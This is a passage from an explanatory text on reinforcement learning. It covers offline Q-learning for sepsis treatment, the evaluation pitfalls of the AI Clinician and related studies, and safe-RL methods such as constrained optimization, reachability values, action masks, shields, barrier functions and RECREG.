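The first step would be to solve the problem exactly for one bearing, as the bus-engine study did for its smaller fleets. The longest-lived bearing has fewer than 3,000 possible states, so this would take little computing. If the best policy at γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 500 includes repairs, as expected from the arithmetic, then discounting alone does not explain why DQN made none.

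The researchers could then train some agents with their original exploration method and others with one that starts many episodes close to a failure. For each run, they could select one checkpoint by undiscounted cost and another by discounted cost. The discounted tests should also start close to a failure, because discounting gives little weight to even the first failure when a test starts at the beginning of an episode.

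Penalties of 1,000 and 10,000 would be the most informative to test. If checkpoint selection caused the failures at 1,000, changing the selection rule should produce policies that repair bearings, even with the original exploration. If poor exploration caused the failures at 10,000, starting episodes near failure should help under either selection rule. If neither change helps, the cause may lie in the network or its training settings. Three runs per setting are too few for this test, especially since one run accounts for DQN's entire improvement at 10,000. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some of their PPO differences fall within one standard deviation.

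The results also do not show that planning is better than learning in general. The planner had to prevent every failure, while the agents could trade failures against other costs. Lee and colleagues chose this difference deliberately and say that a fair test would give both the same objective. Both methods were also given each bearing's exact remaining life, which a real plant would have to estimate.

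With the study's finite penalties, whether the planner prevented failures would depend on how many steps ahead it planned. Over 20 steps, rescuing a bearing lowers the total reward by at most about 45, so the planner would prevent failures even at a penalty of 100. If it could plan over all 8,000 steps, it would let all six bearings fail at every penalty up to 5,000, just as DQN did.

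## Learning from past records when trials are too dangerous

The bearing study used a simulator, where a failure wasted only computing time. Doctors can't let a learning program try out doses on patients, but hospitals hold detailed records of past treatments and their results. Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on such records alone, so training puts nobody at risk. Q-learning looks well suited to this because it can learn about one policy from data produced by another. The drawback is that the agent can't identify wrong estimates by trying actions and observing the results.

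### How untried actions get high values

Offline Q-learning keeps the update of a DQN but replaces the growing replay buffer with a fixed set of transitions. Suppose the reward is 1 if a patient survives and 0 otherwise, without discounting, so that a Q-value is a chance of survival. In state s′, doctors gave either a low dose, worth 0.80, or a medium dose, worth 0.70. They never gave the maximum dose, which would be worth 0.40. The network has an output for every action, so it produces a value for the maximum dose too, say 0.95. Training then goes wrong in these steps:

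1. The program draws a recorded transition from an earlier state s to s′.
2. It computes the Q-values of all actions in s′ and gets 0.80, 0.70 and 0.95.
3. The max selects 0.95, so the target for the recorded action in s is 0.95 instead of 0.80.
4. The update raises the value in s, and later updates carry the error to the states before it.
5. No recorded transition starts with the maximum dose in s′, so that estimate never gets a target of its own.
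6. The finished policy gives the maximum dose in s′.

An agent that could act would try the maximum dose, observe the poor result and lower its estimate, but an agent learning only from past records cannot. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting error in its estimates for unrecorded actions extrapolation error. This error can inflate the learned values even if those estimates are not too high on average, because the max selects the ones that are too high.

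Medical records leave many such gaps. In *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026) examine ICU-Sepsis, a simulated environment built from intensive-care records with 25 possible treatments. In an average state, only about three of the 25 appear more than 20 times in the records. If all 25 value estimates were equally likely to be the largest, the max would select one of the other treatments about 87% of the time.

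This error occurs even with good data. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup trained a relative of DQN for continuous actions on a million transitions from an expert controlling a simulated hopping robot. The offline agent soon began choosing actions the expert had not taken, and it failed to learn the task. In another test, two agents learned from the same data, but only one had chosen the actions that produced it, and the other did worse in every trial.

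DQN itself failed in a similar test on nine Atari games. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) trained it on 10 million transitions from one partly trained player. An earlier experiment had succeeded with 50 million transitions, but those came from a DQN's whole training history, which included many different policies and their mistakes. A hospital's records are closer to the single player's data, because its doctors follow broadly similar practices and avoid treatments they expect to do harm.

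### Two remedies and what they give up

Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) lowers the values of actions that the records don't support. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual loss:

L = α × average of [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_rec) ] + ½ × average of [ target − Q(s, a_rec) ]²

Here a_rec is the recorded action, the sum runs over all actions, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Log Σ exp Q is a smooth version of the maximum, so reducing it mainly lowers the highest estimates. Subtracting Q(s, a_rec) raises the estimates for recorded actions. Suppose two recorded doses, each used half the time, have estimates of 10, and an unrecorded dose has an estimate of 12. The penalty pushes the unrecorded dose's estimate down with a strength of 0.79α and each recorded dose's estimate up with a strength of 0.39α.

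For recorded actions, the squared error limits the shift. If each Q-value has its own table entry, setting the gradient to zero gives

Q(s, a) = target − α(p/f − 1)

where f is the action's share of the recorded decisions in that state and p is exp Q(s, a) divided by the sum of exp Q over all actions. For a treatment with f = 1% and p = 20%, the estimate ends up 19α below its target. For one with f = 80% and p = 40%, it ends up 0.5α above. CQL can therefore reject a rare treatment even if every patient who received it survived.

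In return, Kumar and colleagues prove that a large enough α will, with high probability, keep the policy's estimated value from exceeding its true value, though individual Q-values can still be too high. With more data, a smaller α is enough. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the excessive pessimism by using longer stretches of recorded reward. Their method consistently beat one-step methods on a standard set of offline tasks.

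Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) removes unusual actions from the choice altogether. A second network learns G(a|s), the probability that the recorded policy takes action a in state s. The agent may choose an action only if

G(a|s) / max G(a′|s) > τ

The same restriction applies to the max in the target. With τ = 0, the method is ordinary Q-learning, and as τ approaches 1, it becomes imitation of the most common action. In the Atari tests, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues used τ = 0.3. If doctors chose their most common dose half the time, this setting would exclude every dose they chose less than 15% of the time.

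BCQ outperformed every other offline method on all nine games. On most of them, though, it only matched the player that had produced the data, with that player's random moves removed, and the researchers describe the result as closer to "robust imitation". The threshold also measures only how common an action is, so it allows a harmful one if enough doctors choose it.

### Sepsis treatment as a Q-learning problem

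In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Besides treating the infection, doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. They still disagree about how much of each a patient needs.

The best-known attempt to learn the doses is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. A year earlier, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, had trained a deep Q-network on the same problem. Both teams used MIMIC-III, a database from a Boston teaching hospital, and divided each patient's record into 4-hour windows. In each window, the choice was between five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, where the lowest level was none.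 This gives 25 combinations. The methods otherwise differed:

| | AI Clinician | Deep Q-network |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | 17,083 admissions, part held back for testing | 17,898 patients, part held back for testing |
| Patient's state | One of 750 groups of similar patients | 48 separate measurements |
| Q-values | A table | A neural network |
| Final reward | +100 for surviving 90 days, −100 for death | +15 for surviving intensive care, −15 for death |
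| Rewards on the way | None | Changes in organ failure and lactate |

The AI Clinician uses a table instead of a DQN. Its developers counted how often patients moved from one group to another after each treatment, left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and calculated the best policy for the resulting table. This removes many of the untried actions that cause errors in a DQN. But patients in the same group can differ in ways that matter for treatment.

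The records cover at most 72 hours, or 18 decisions. With γ = 0.99, as in the AI Clinician, a reward 17 steps later keeps 84% of its weight. Discounting and long chains of bootstrapping therefore cause much less trouble here than in the tasks with hundreds of steps, and the main difficulties come from the records.

Raghu and colleagues added rewards for short-term progress. They used the SOFA score, which rises with organ failure, and the level of lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen. The reward for each window was

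−0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

with a further −0.025 if the SOFA score stayed the same above zero. The function tanh limits the lactate term to between −2 and 2. This creates a loophole of the kind that misled the bicycle agent. If lactate jumps by 3 in one window, the reward falls by 1.99. If it then drops by 1 in each of three windows, the reward rises by 4.57. The lactate is back where it started, but the agent has gained 2.58 before discounting, about a sixth of the reward for survival.

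The network learned to use vasopressors sparingly in patients with SOFA scores up to 15, much as doctors did. Above 15, there were few records and the policy differed from the doctors'. Raghu and colleagues advised against relying on it for those patients. An earlier deep-learning paper, *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017), suggested that learned policies might cut hospital mortality by 1.8 to 3.6%, from a baseline of 13.7%.

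### The same records, different treatments

Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, tested how much such policies depend on design choices. They trained several versions of a similar network on data from 7,956 MIMIC-III patients. The baseline version used 1-hour windows, an LSTM summary of each patient's history, and a reward for each change in the predicted risk of death within 30 days. Nobody knows the correct treatments, so they compared what each version recommended.

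| Change to the baseline | Effect on the recommendations |
|---|---|
| Leave out earlier treatments | Vasopressors at every step, with average doses 1.6 to 1.8 times as high; fluids 1.7 to 3.1 times |
| Use 4-hour windows | Vasopressors 40% more often, fluids alone 34% less often |
| Reward long-term outcomes | High fluid doses more often, with more variation between random seeds |
| Replace the LSTM with a similar network, a GRU | Fluids significantly more often |
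| Change only the random seed | Similar estimated value, but different use of vasopressors |

The first result has a plausible explanation. Too much fluid can flood the lungs, and the harm builds up over many doses, so doctors hold back when a patient has already had a lot. If the state leaves out earlier treatment, a patient who needs more fluid can look the same as one who has had too much, and the network overestimates the value of further treatment. All three earlier sepsis DQNs that Lu and colleagues examined left earlier treatment out of the state.

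The other differences are harder to explain away. There is no medical reason to prefer an LSTM to a GRU, or one random seed to another. When policies give different doses but have similar estimated values, a hospital has no basis for choosing between them. The evidence on rewards is harder to interpret, because in that comparison Lu and colleagues stopped training after 15,000 steps instead of 100,000 and selected the long-term policies by a different rule.

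In patients with SOFA scores below 5, the networks were five to seven times as likely as doctors to give vasopressors. In the sickest patients, they rarely gave the highest doses, while doctors often did. An earlier network built by Raghu and colleagues also rarely gave the highest doses to the sickest patients, but it used vasopressors sparingly in the least sick. Even the direction of the disagreement with doctors therefore depends on how researchers build the system.

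### How few patients decide the result

Lu and colleagues compared recommendations partly because estimates of a new policy's value are unreliable. These estimates usually come from importance sampling, which here multiplies together the weights across a patient's whole record.

Suppose the new policy always recommends one treatment, and in every state doctors choose that treatment two-thirds of the time. Each matching step multiplies a patient's weight by 1/(2/3) = 1.5, and a mismatch sets it to 0. The average weight per step is 1, as it should be, and its second moment, the average of its square, is

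(2/3) × 1.5² = 1.5

If matches are independent, the second moment of the weights over 20 steps is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. Only one patient in 3,300 matches at every step, and that patient has a weight of 3,300. About five of 17,000 patients would therefore determine the result.

The AI Clinician's developers used a weighted version that divides by the sum of the weights. This prevents enormous estimates but introduces a bias, and a few patients can still dominate the estimate. They also let the evaluated policy deviate from its recommendation 1% of the time, so that a mismatch would not reduce a patient's weight to zero. If that 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 treatments, one mismatch in the example still cuts a patient's weight by a factor of about 1,200.

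Their results on a second database, with 79,073 admissions, show why this matters. The median estimated value was 56.9 for the doctors' policy and 84.5 for the AI policy. In that database, 16.4% of patients died in hospital. For records of 18 steps, the expected return is therefore

(0.836 − 0.164) × 100 × 0.99¹⁷ ≈ 56.6

which is close to the doctors' figure. If every patient survived, it would be 84.3. Read literally, the AI policy's value means that almost nobody would die. A few heavily weighted survivors are a more likely explanation than a nearly perfect treatment.

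Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out another odd result in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. A policy of giving no drugs at all scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the model. They argued that the evaluation largely ignores difficult patients whenever the AI policy differs from what the doctors did, while the doctors' score includes those patients' deaths.

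Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that only patients who received no drugs match the no-drug policy, and these are the healthiest. This explains the odd result, but it also confirms that the method can overrate a policy because of which patients happen to match it. Komorowski and colleagues added that the AI policy can't owe its score to the same effect, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. But the patients who match the AI policy could still differ from the rest in some other way that raises its score.

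The two groups also disagreed about the length of the time windows and about rewards. Jeter and colleagues warned that a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover after a vasopressor within four hours, so the averaged record may show the drug being given at normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse and called it a compromise with the available data. Lu and colleagues later found that longer windows increased vasopressor use, which makes the concern more serious. On rewards, Jeter and colleagues wanted credit for keeping blood pressure up. Komorowski and colleagues replied by citing trials in which treatments that improved short-term measurements led to worse survival, which is a good reason not to reward blood pressure alone.

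In Jeter and colleagues' most striking example, their own reconstruction of the system recommended no treatment for a patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. This is weaker evidence because the reconstruction used different data and 1-hour windows, and the example concerns a single patient.

### Causes that the records leave out

Even unlimited data would not solve the problem that records can omit doctors' reasons for giving a treatment. Suppose 2,000 patients have identical records, but doctors can see that half of them are gravely ill. A drug lowers mortality from 50% to 40% in the gravely ill and from 10% to 5% in the others. Doctors give it to 80% of the gravely ill and 20% of the others.

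| | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravely ill | 800 | 320 | 200 | 100 |
| Less ill | 200 | 10 | 800 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 330 | 1,000 | 180 |

The drug helps both groups, yet treated patients die nearly twice as often as untreated ones. Offline Q-learning would therefore learn to withhold it. CQL and BCQ would not prevent this, because giving and withholding the drug are both common in the records. Importance weights would not prevent it either, because they use only the recorded state.

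Decisions to stop treatment cause a similar distortion. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that doctors often withdraw vasopressors because a dying patient has moved to comfort care, and that the data contain no label for this. An agent may see only a falling dose in a very sick patient. The AI Clinician's developers tried to exclude such cases by removing patients whose vasopressors had stopped by the end of the recorded period and who died within 24 hours of that point. That rule cannot identify every patient who moved to comfort care.

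Treatment decisions missing from the records can also change which policy looks best. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) used MIMIC-III data to compare always giving intravenous fluid with never giving it, based on an illness score where lower is better. An existing method estimated scores of 66.3 for always giving fluid and 67.2 for never giving it, with overlapping margins of error. A method that allows for hidden actions estimated 62.1 and 68.6, with no overlap. The second method shows a clearer difference between the policies, but its result is only as reliable as its assumptions about what is hidden.

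Building a simulated patient from the records avoids importance weights but requires a guess about every rare treatment. By default, ICU-Sepsis assumes that a rare treatment works like the average of the common ones in the same state. It can also assume that the patient dies. Alif and colleagues calculated survival under both rules:

| Policy | Survival if rare treatments are average | Survival if they are fatal | Patients who get a rare treatment |
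|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ, limited to common treatments | 80.3% | 80.3% | 0% |
| BCQ, without that limit | 80.2% | 70.5% | 13.3% |
| CQL, without that limit | 78.5% | 76.2% | 3.6% |
| Doctors | 78.2% | 41.6% | 47.6% |
| Random choice | 78.0% | 0.8% | 98.9% |

Under the default rule, choosing treatments at random looks about as good as following doctors' choices. Alif and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a range for each policy and ranking one above another only if their ranges don't overlap. Among comparisons in which rare treatments could matter, 6.6% passed this test without further assumptions, and 46.3% passed when rare treatments were assumed to be no better than the common ones they replace. The ranges treat the data on common treatments as exact. In simulations where those data had to be estimated, about one in ten of the comparisons that passed was wrong.

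### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In the largest recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning for the narrower decision of when to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. The study covered 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. According to ESICM's summary for intensive-care doctors, also titled *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), the model was trained on 3,608 of these patients, and 10,217 came from outside datasets. This external validation was much broader than that of the early DQN studies.

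ICU Management & Practice (2025) reports that the reward also changed to include both survival and stable circulation, the two sides of the earlier dispute. The model recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. Lesnick, a clinician who reviewed the study, reports that the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment matched the model's recommendations, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients.

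That result is an association in past records, and unrecorded reasons for starting the drug could explain part of it. Lesnick called the study interesting but not practice-changing. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care doctor Natalie Achamallah said the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. The researchers plan to introduce the model in hospitals, according to HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock*.

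Other recent studies also combine better methods with retrospective tests. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, applied CQL to steroid dosing and checked the policy on a second database. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) evaluated its policy partly by agreement with doctors, because the policy could not be tested on live patients. Measuring agreement can expose bizarre advice, but it can't show that a policy improves on the doctors' decisions, since a perfect copy of those decisions would score highest. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) draw rewards from clinicians' written notes, which describe recovery and the burden of treatment better than laboratory values do. The notes also contain doctors' judgements, so the reward may inherit their mistakes.

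According to a trial description on SYFRAH, the AI Clinician's developers first showed its advice to off-duty doctors using anonymized patient data, then planned to run it at the bedside in four British intensive-care units. The registry entry *AI Clinician XP2* (2023) lists the bedside study as observational, with a target of 64 participants. A study of that size can reveal technical faults and advice that doctors reject, but it is too small to detect a realistic effect on survival. A randomized trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 18%.

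### The case for advice

The developers' main defence is that these systems advise doctors rather than replace them. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician as nowhere near ready to set doses directly. They hoped it would narrow the wide variation in treatment to a more reasonable range. They reported that in 513 of the system's 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched its recommendation. In the other 237, doctors had seldom done what it recommended, so a doctor would have more reason to question the advice.

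A doctor at the bedside can use information the records lack, such as a patient's appearance or a decision to move to comfort care. The doctor's oversight protects well against obvious errors, like withholding vasopressors while blood pressure collapses, but less well against a fluid dose that is slightly too high for many patients. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to such advice, notes that a treatment's effect on an individual sepsis patient is largely unknowable. A doctor who follows bad advice may therefore see no sign of the mistake.

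Advice can also affect doctors' decisions when they don't follow it exactly, so counting only how often they accept a recommendation would miss some of its influence. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) separates physicians' choices into plans the AI mentioned, neighbouring doses and other plans, and compares each with experts' ratings.

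Lu and colleagues propose using the policies to generate hypotheses. Researchers would look for situations where many differently built policies recommend the same treatment, ask specialists whether the advice makes sense, and estimate its effect with more stable statistical methods. A rule about one decision, such as when to start vasopressin, is much easier to test in a randomized trial than a policy that chooses among 25 dose combinations every four hours.

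## Keeping a learned policy inside safe limits

A doctor can reject dangerous advice, but nobody can review every command from a controller that acts many times a second, so such a controller needs automatic limits. A DQN's training objective does not supply them, because it maximizes a sum of rewards in which enough small gains can outweigh a disaster. This happened with the car reward that scored driving above parking even with a crash almost every 1,000 kilometres. A safety rule such as "the pressure must never exceed 10 bar" depends only on the highest pressure reached, so no amount of output can make up for breaking it.

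### Limits on the average cost

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, describe constrained optimization as the most common approach to safe reinforcement learning. The agent receives a second signal, the cost c, which might be 1 when the system breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. Let R be the expected discounted sum of rewards and C the expected discounted sum of costs. The problem is then to

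maximize R subject to C ≤ d

where d is the permitted cost. The usual method combines the two into a Lagrangian:

L = R − λ(C − d)

For a fixed multiplier λ, the agent learns from the reward r − λc. The training program raises λ when the measured cost is above d and lowers it, but never below 0, when the cost is below d. This automates the search for a large enough penalty, but the program still has to observe violations to measure the cost.

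The earlier shortcut gains 5 points per run but causes a crash once in 1,000 runs. If the limit is one crash in 2,000 runs, the best policy within the limit takes the shortcut in half of the runs, chosen at random. A DQN without exploration cannot mix its choices like this. The agent does best by always taking the shortcut when λ is below 5,000 and never taking it when λ is above, so the DQN can switch between these extremes as λ moves back and forth across 5,000. The average crash rate during training may meet the limit even though many of the policies used during training break it.

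A policy that meets the limit can still cause crashes. A plant that completes 10,000 runs a year would have about five. If the cost measures degrees above a temperature limit and d is 1, a policy can stay within bounds in 99 runs, overshoot by 100 degrees in the next, and still meet the limit because the average overshoot is 1 degree. Discounting the cost weakens the limit further. With γ = 0.99, a failure that is guaranteed to happen after 500 steps adds only 0.0066 to C, so the policy can still satisfy a limit of 0.01.

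### The worst margin along the path

Reachability analysis, a method from control theory, replaces the sum with the worst moment. Engineers define a margin h(s) that is positive when a state obeys the rule and negative when it breaks it. A state's value is the smallest margin on the path ahead if the controller does its best to keep that margin large. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives the corresponding Bellman equation, here with s′ as the next state:

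V(s) = min{ h(s), max V(s′) }

The maximum is over the available actions. Suppose a reactor in state A is 5 degrees below its limit. High power leads to state B, which is 2 degrees below the limit, but by then the reaction is too strong to stop and every action leads to state C, 1 degree above the limit. Low power leads to state D, where the reactor can stay 3 degrees below the limit. The values are

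V(C) = −1 and V(D) = 3

V(B) = min{2, −1} = −1

V(A) = min{5, max(−1, 3)} = 3

State B satisfies the rule but has a negative value because failure is already unavoidable. The controller should therefore choose low power in state A, regardless of the reward for high power.

This equation alone is a poor training target because it can have several solutions. If a reactor stays at a margin of 5, the equation becomes V = min{5, V}, which any value up to 5 satisfies. A network that starts at −3 would never correct itself. Fisac and colleagues solved this problem in 2019 by adding a discount factor. *λ-Reachability* (2026) gives their equation for a fixed policy. With positive values meaning safe and the best action at each step, it becomes

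V(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ min{ h(s), max V(s′) }

For the steady reactor, the equation now has only one solution, V = 5. A DQN can use the right-hand side as its target and keep its replay buffer and target network. In the reactor example with γ = 0.99, high power in A has a Q-value of −0.91 and low power has a Q-value of 3.02, so the signs are still correct.

The signs can be wrong when a failure becomes unavoidable long before it happens. Suppose the margin stays at 5 until it drops to −1, and nothing can prevent the drop. The discounted value k steps earlier is 5 − 6γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, this is positive 19 or more steps before the failure, so a state that will certainly lead to failure looks safe. With γ = 0.999, it is positive 183 or more steps before. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different discounted equation that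 is meant to keep the boundary between safe and unsafe states correct.

Random outcomes cause a similar problem if the network averages over next states. A 99% chance of a margin of 5 and a 1% chance of −1 average to 4.94, which looks very safe. A stricter version always assumes the worst possible disturbance. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this approach, which protects against rare events but can make the controller very cautious.

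Learned safety values also share the weaknesses of other Q-values. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that learning safety values takes many samples and that forgetting makes it hard to guarantee safety within a limited number of training steps.

### Reaching a goal without being doomed afterwards

Most controllers also have a task to complete. In a reach-avoid problem, the agent has to reach a goal without breaking the rule on the way. Let g(s) be positive only inside the goal. The discounted equation is then

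V(s) = (1 − γ) min{g(s), h(s)} + γ min{ max[g(s), max V(s′)], h(s) }

A positive value is meant to show that the agent can reach the goal safely, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent stays safe afterward. If state B in the reactor example is the goal, with g(B) = 1, its undiscounted value is min{max[1, −1], 2} = 1. The run therefore counts as a success even though the reactor overheats one step later.

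In *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) showed this flaw with a DQN in a small grid world. The agent drifted steadily upward and could steer left or right or go straight. When trained on the reach-avoid equation, it avoided the obstacle on the way to the goal but sometimes arrived at a point from which it could not avoid a later collision.

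The remedy first calculates the plain safety value of each state, as in the previous example, and then replaces g(s) with the smaller of g(s) and that safety value. In state B, this changes the goal margin from 1 to −1, so reaching it no longer counts as success. The grid-world agent trained this way reached the goal and stayed safe. The comparison shows the two kinds of path but includes no failure rates.

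For harder tasks, Sharpless and colleagues built the same idea into PPO. Their method came first or second on every task across four simulated systems, including an F-16. The theory assumes each action has a predictable result, so they also tested the method on a simulated running robot with noise added to its movements. The method still did best on the goal-and-safety task at moderate noise, but at the highest level all the methods did equally badly.

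### How masks and shields intervene

Even with a correctly designed objective, the network may make wrong decisions. Engineers can use masks and shields to restrict the actions it can take.

1. They write down the rule, for example that a cart must not run off the end of its track.
2. They build a simplified model that lists every state that might follow each action.
3. A program marks all states that break the rule as unsafe.
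4. The program also marks any state in which every action might lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more.
5. In each remaining state, it allows only the actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

An action mask removes disallowed actions before the agent compares Q-values, while a shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the choice if it is not allowed.

The fourth step prevents the controller from running out of safe actions. Suppose a cart can change its speed by at most 1 at each time step and then moves a number of cells equal to its new speed. It has 4 cells of track left and a speed of 3. A shield that checks only the next position would let the cart keep its speed, which leaves 1 cell. Even with full braking, the cart would then move 2 cells and run off the track. Stopping from a speed of 3 takes 2 + 1 = 3 cells, so a shield that has worked backward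 makes the cart brake immediately.

The model can still be wrong, because brakes wear out and sensors fail. Engineers must therefore decide in advance what the system should do if no allowed action is left. It could take the least risky action, begin a shutdown or hand control to a person. Without such a rule, a program that sets the Q-values of forbidden actions to minus infinity may choose arbitrarily when every action is forbidden.

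*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) points out that a shield's protection does not depend on how the learning algorithm works. Engineers can therefore rely on a simple, checkable monitor without formally checking the finished network. According to the paper, the method's main downside is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, and when. A poorly chosen rule also protects poorly, as in the bearing study, where the mask forbade waiting but let the crew repair the wrong bearing.

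### Training behind a mask or shield

A mask must also apply to the maximum in the training target:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′), over the allowed actions a′ only

Suppose the best allowed action in the next state is worth 8, and the network values a forbidden action at 20. With γ = 0.99 and no immediate reward, the correct target is 7.92, but taking the maximum over all actions, including the forbidden one, gives 19.8. The agent never takes the forbidden action, so no experience corrects the network's estimate of 20, as with the untried doses in the medical records.

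Goodall and Belardinelli handle this by training the value of every rejected action toward 0. If rewards are never negative, an allowed action is always worth at least 0, so a rejected action cannot raise the maximum value. But if each step gives a reward of −1, an allowed action can be worth −100, and a rejected action valued at 0 would look like the best choice. Their convergence proof therefore requires non-negative rewards. One of their test tasks, in which an agent manages a streaming buffer, has only zero or negative rewards, so the proof does not cover it as stated.

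The program also has to store the action that was actually taken. Suppose the agent proposes full power, the shield substitutes low power and nothing goes wrong. If the replay buffer records full power with that result, the network learns that full power is harmless. If it records low power, the data are correct but don't show that full power is dangerous. Either way, the agent may depend on the shield.

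*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found that agents trained behind a shield outperformed agents that received one only after training. An agent trained without a shield may rely on unsafe actions, and when the shield blocks those, its other choices may work badly.

### Barrier functions and a humanoid robot

A barrier function limits how fast a safety margin may shrink. In its step-by-step form, the condition is

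h(s′) ≥ ρh(s)

with ρ between 0 and 1. If a robot is 100 centimetres from a wall and ρ = 0.9, it may move at most 10 centimetres closer in the next step. At a distance of 10 centimetres, it may move only 1 centimetre closer. The distance after k steps is at least 100 × 0.9ᵏ, so the robot never reaches the wall.

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses a continuous version that limits the robot's speed toward an obstacle to αh. When h is half a metre and α = 2, the limit is 1 metre per second. If the policy outputs a speed of 1.5, a filter reduces the speed toward the obstacle to 1 and leaves sideways movement unchanged. The filter is a short formula, so it adds little computation to each training step.

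Yang and colleagues also penalized the policy when the filter had to correct its action. One part of the penalty grows with how far the requested action breaks the condition. The other depends on the difference between the requested and corrected actions and never exceeds 1 before weighting. The policy can therefore learn from a dangerous request even though the filter prevents the accident. They used PPO, but a DQN with a few discrete actions could use the same condition to mask unsafe actions.

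The table compares policies trained in four different ways in a simulated world with obstacles. It shows how often each policy reached its goal without a collision in 1,000 random test environments.

| Training | Filter on during test | Filter off during test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

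The policy trained behind the filter without a penalty did worse on its own than one trained with no protection. This is direct evidence that a shield can keep an agent from learning about danger. The penalty accounts for most of the success without a filter, since adding the filter during training raised the success rate by less than a percentage point. However, the filter also prevented violations during training.

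Yang and colleagues emphasize that the combined method can operate without a filter, and they give practical reasons for leaving it out on a walking robot, which has limited computing power and noisy position estimates. In a safety-critical system, though, removing the filter would be hard to justify, since failures rose from 1.0% to 7.3% without it.

They then transferred policies from simulation to a Unitree G1 humanoid robot without further training. The robot avoided obstacles even when its speed command would have caused a collision. It also climbed stairs 0.3 metres high, but caught its feet on them when running a policy trained without the barrier terms. These were demonstrations without a measured failure rate. The barrier calculation also used a simplified model of the robot's movement, so its mathematical guarantee does not cover every way the robot could fall.

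### RECREG and a budget for risk

RECREG is a shielding method for systems whose behavior engineers may not know. It trains a task policy to earn rewards and a separate backup policy to minimize the probability of ever breaking the safety rule.

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The program estimates the probability of a violation if the system takes that action and then follows the backup policy.
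3. If the estimate is below the limit for that step, the system takes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, it takes the backup policy's action.

The risk limits for each step must add up to no more than the total permitted risk. For a total of 5% over 400 steps, an equal division allows 0.0125% per step. The backup policy's costs are not discounted before a violation, so a late accident counts as much as an early one. RECREG can also enforce rules that depend on the past, such as surfacing within 30 steps of picking up a diver, because it tracks progress on each rule as part of the state.

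The method has three versions. The exact one uses the true probability of every transition, the model-based one estimates these probabilities by counting observed transitions, and the model-free one learns the risk directly. Only the exact version guarantees safety from the start of training.

The model-based version's guarantee requires a very large amount of data. The number of visits needed for each state and action grows with

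(H/e)² × S × log(AS/δ)

where H is the number of steps the program looks ahead, e is the permitted error, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. With the published settings for the streaming task, which has only 20 states and two actions, this comes to about 26 billion visits, apart from a constant factor. The guarantee is a worst-case one, and the method worked with far less data. But like the convergence theorem for Q-learning, it requires the agent to try dangerous actions too.

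On eight of nine small test tasks, the model-free version met its safety target or missed it by little more than a percentage point. The exception was a small version of *Pac-Man* with 8,124 states. The agent had to collect one piece of food, worth 1 point, and avoid a ghost in at least 99% of episodes.

| Method | Average reward | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 0.99 | 39.6% |
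| Q-learning with a fixed penalty | 0.93 | 88.3% |
| PPO with a Lagrangian | 0.98 | 89.1% |
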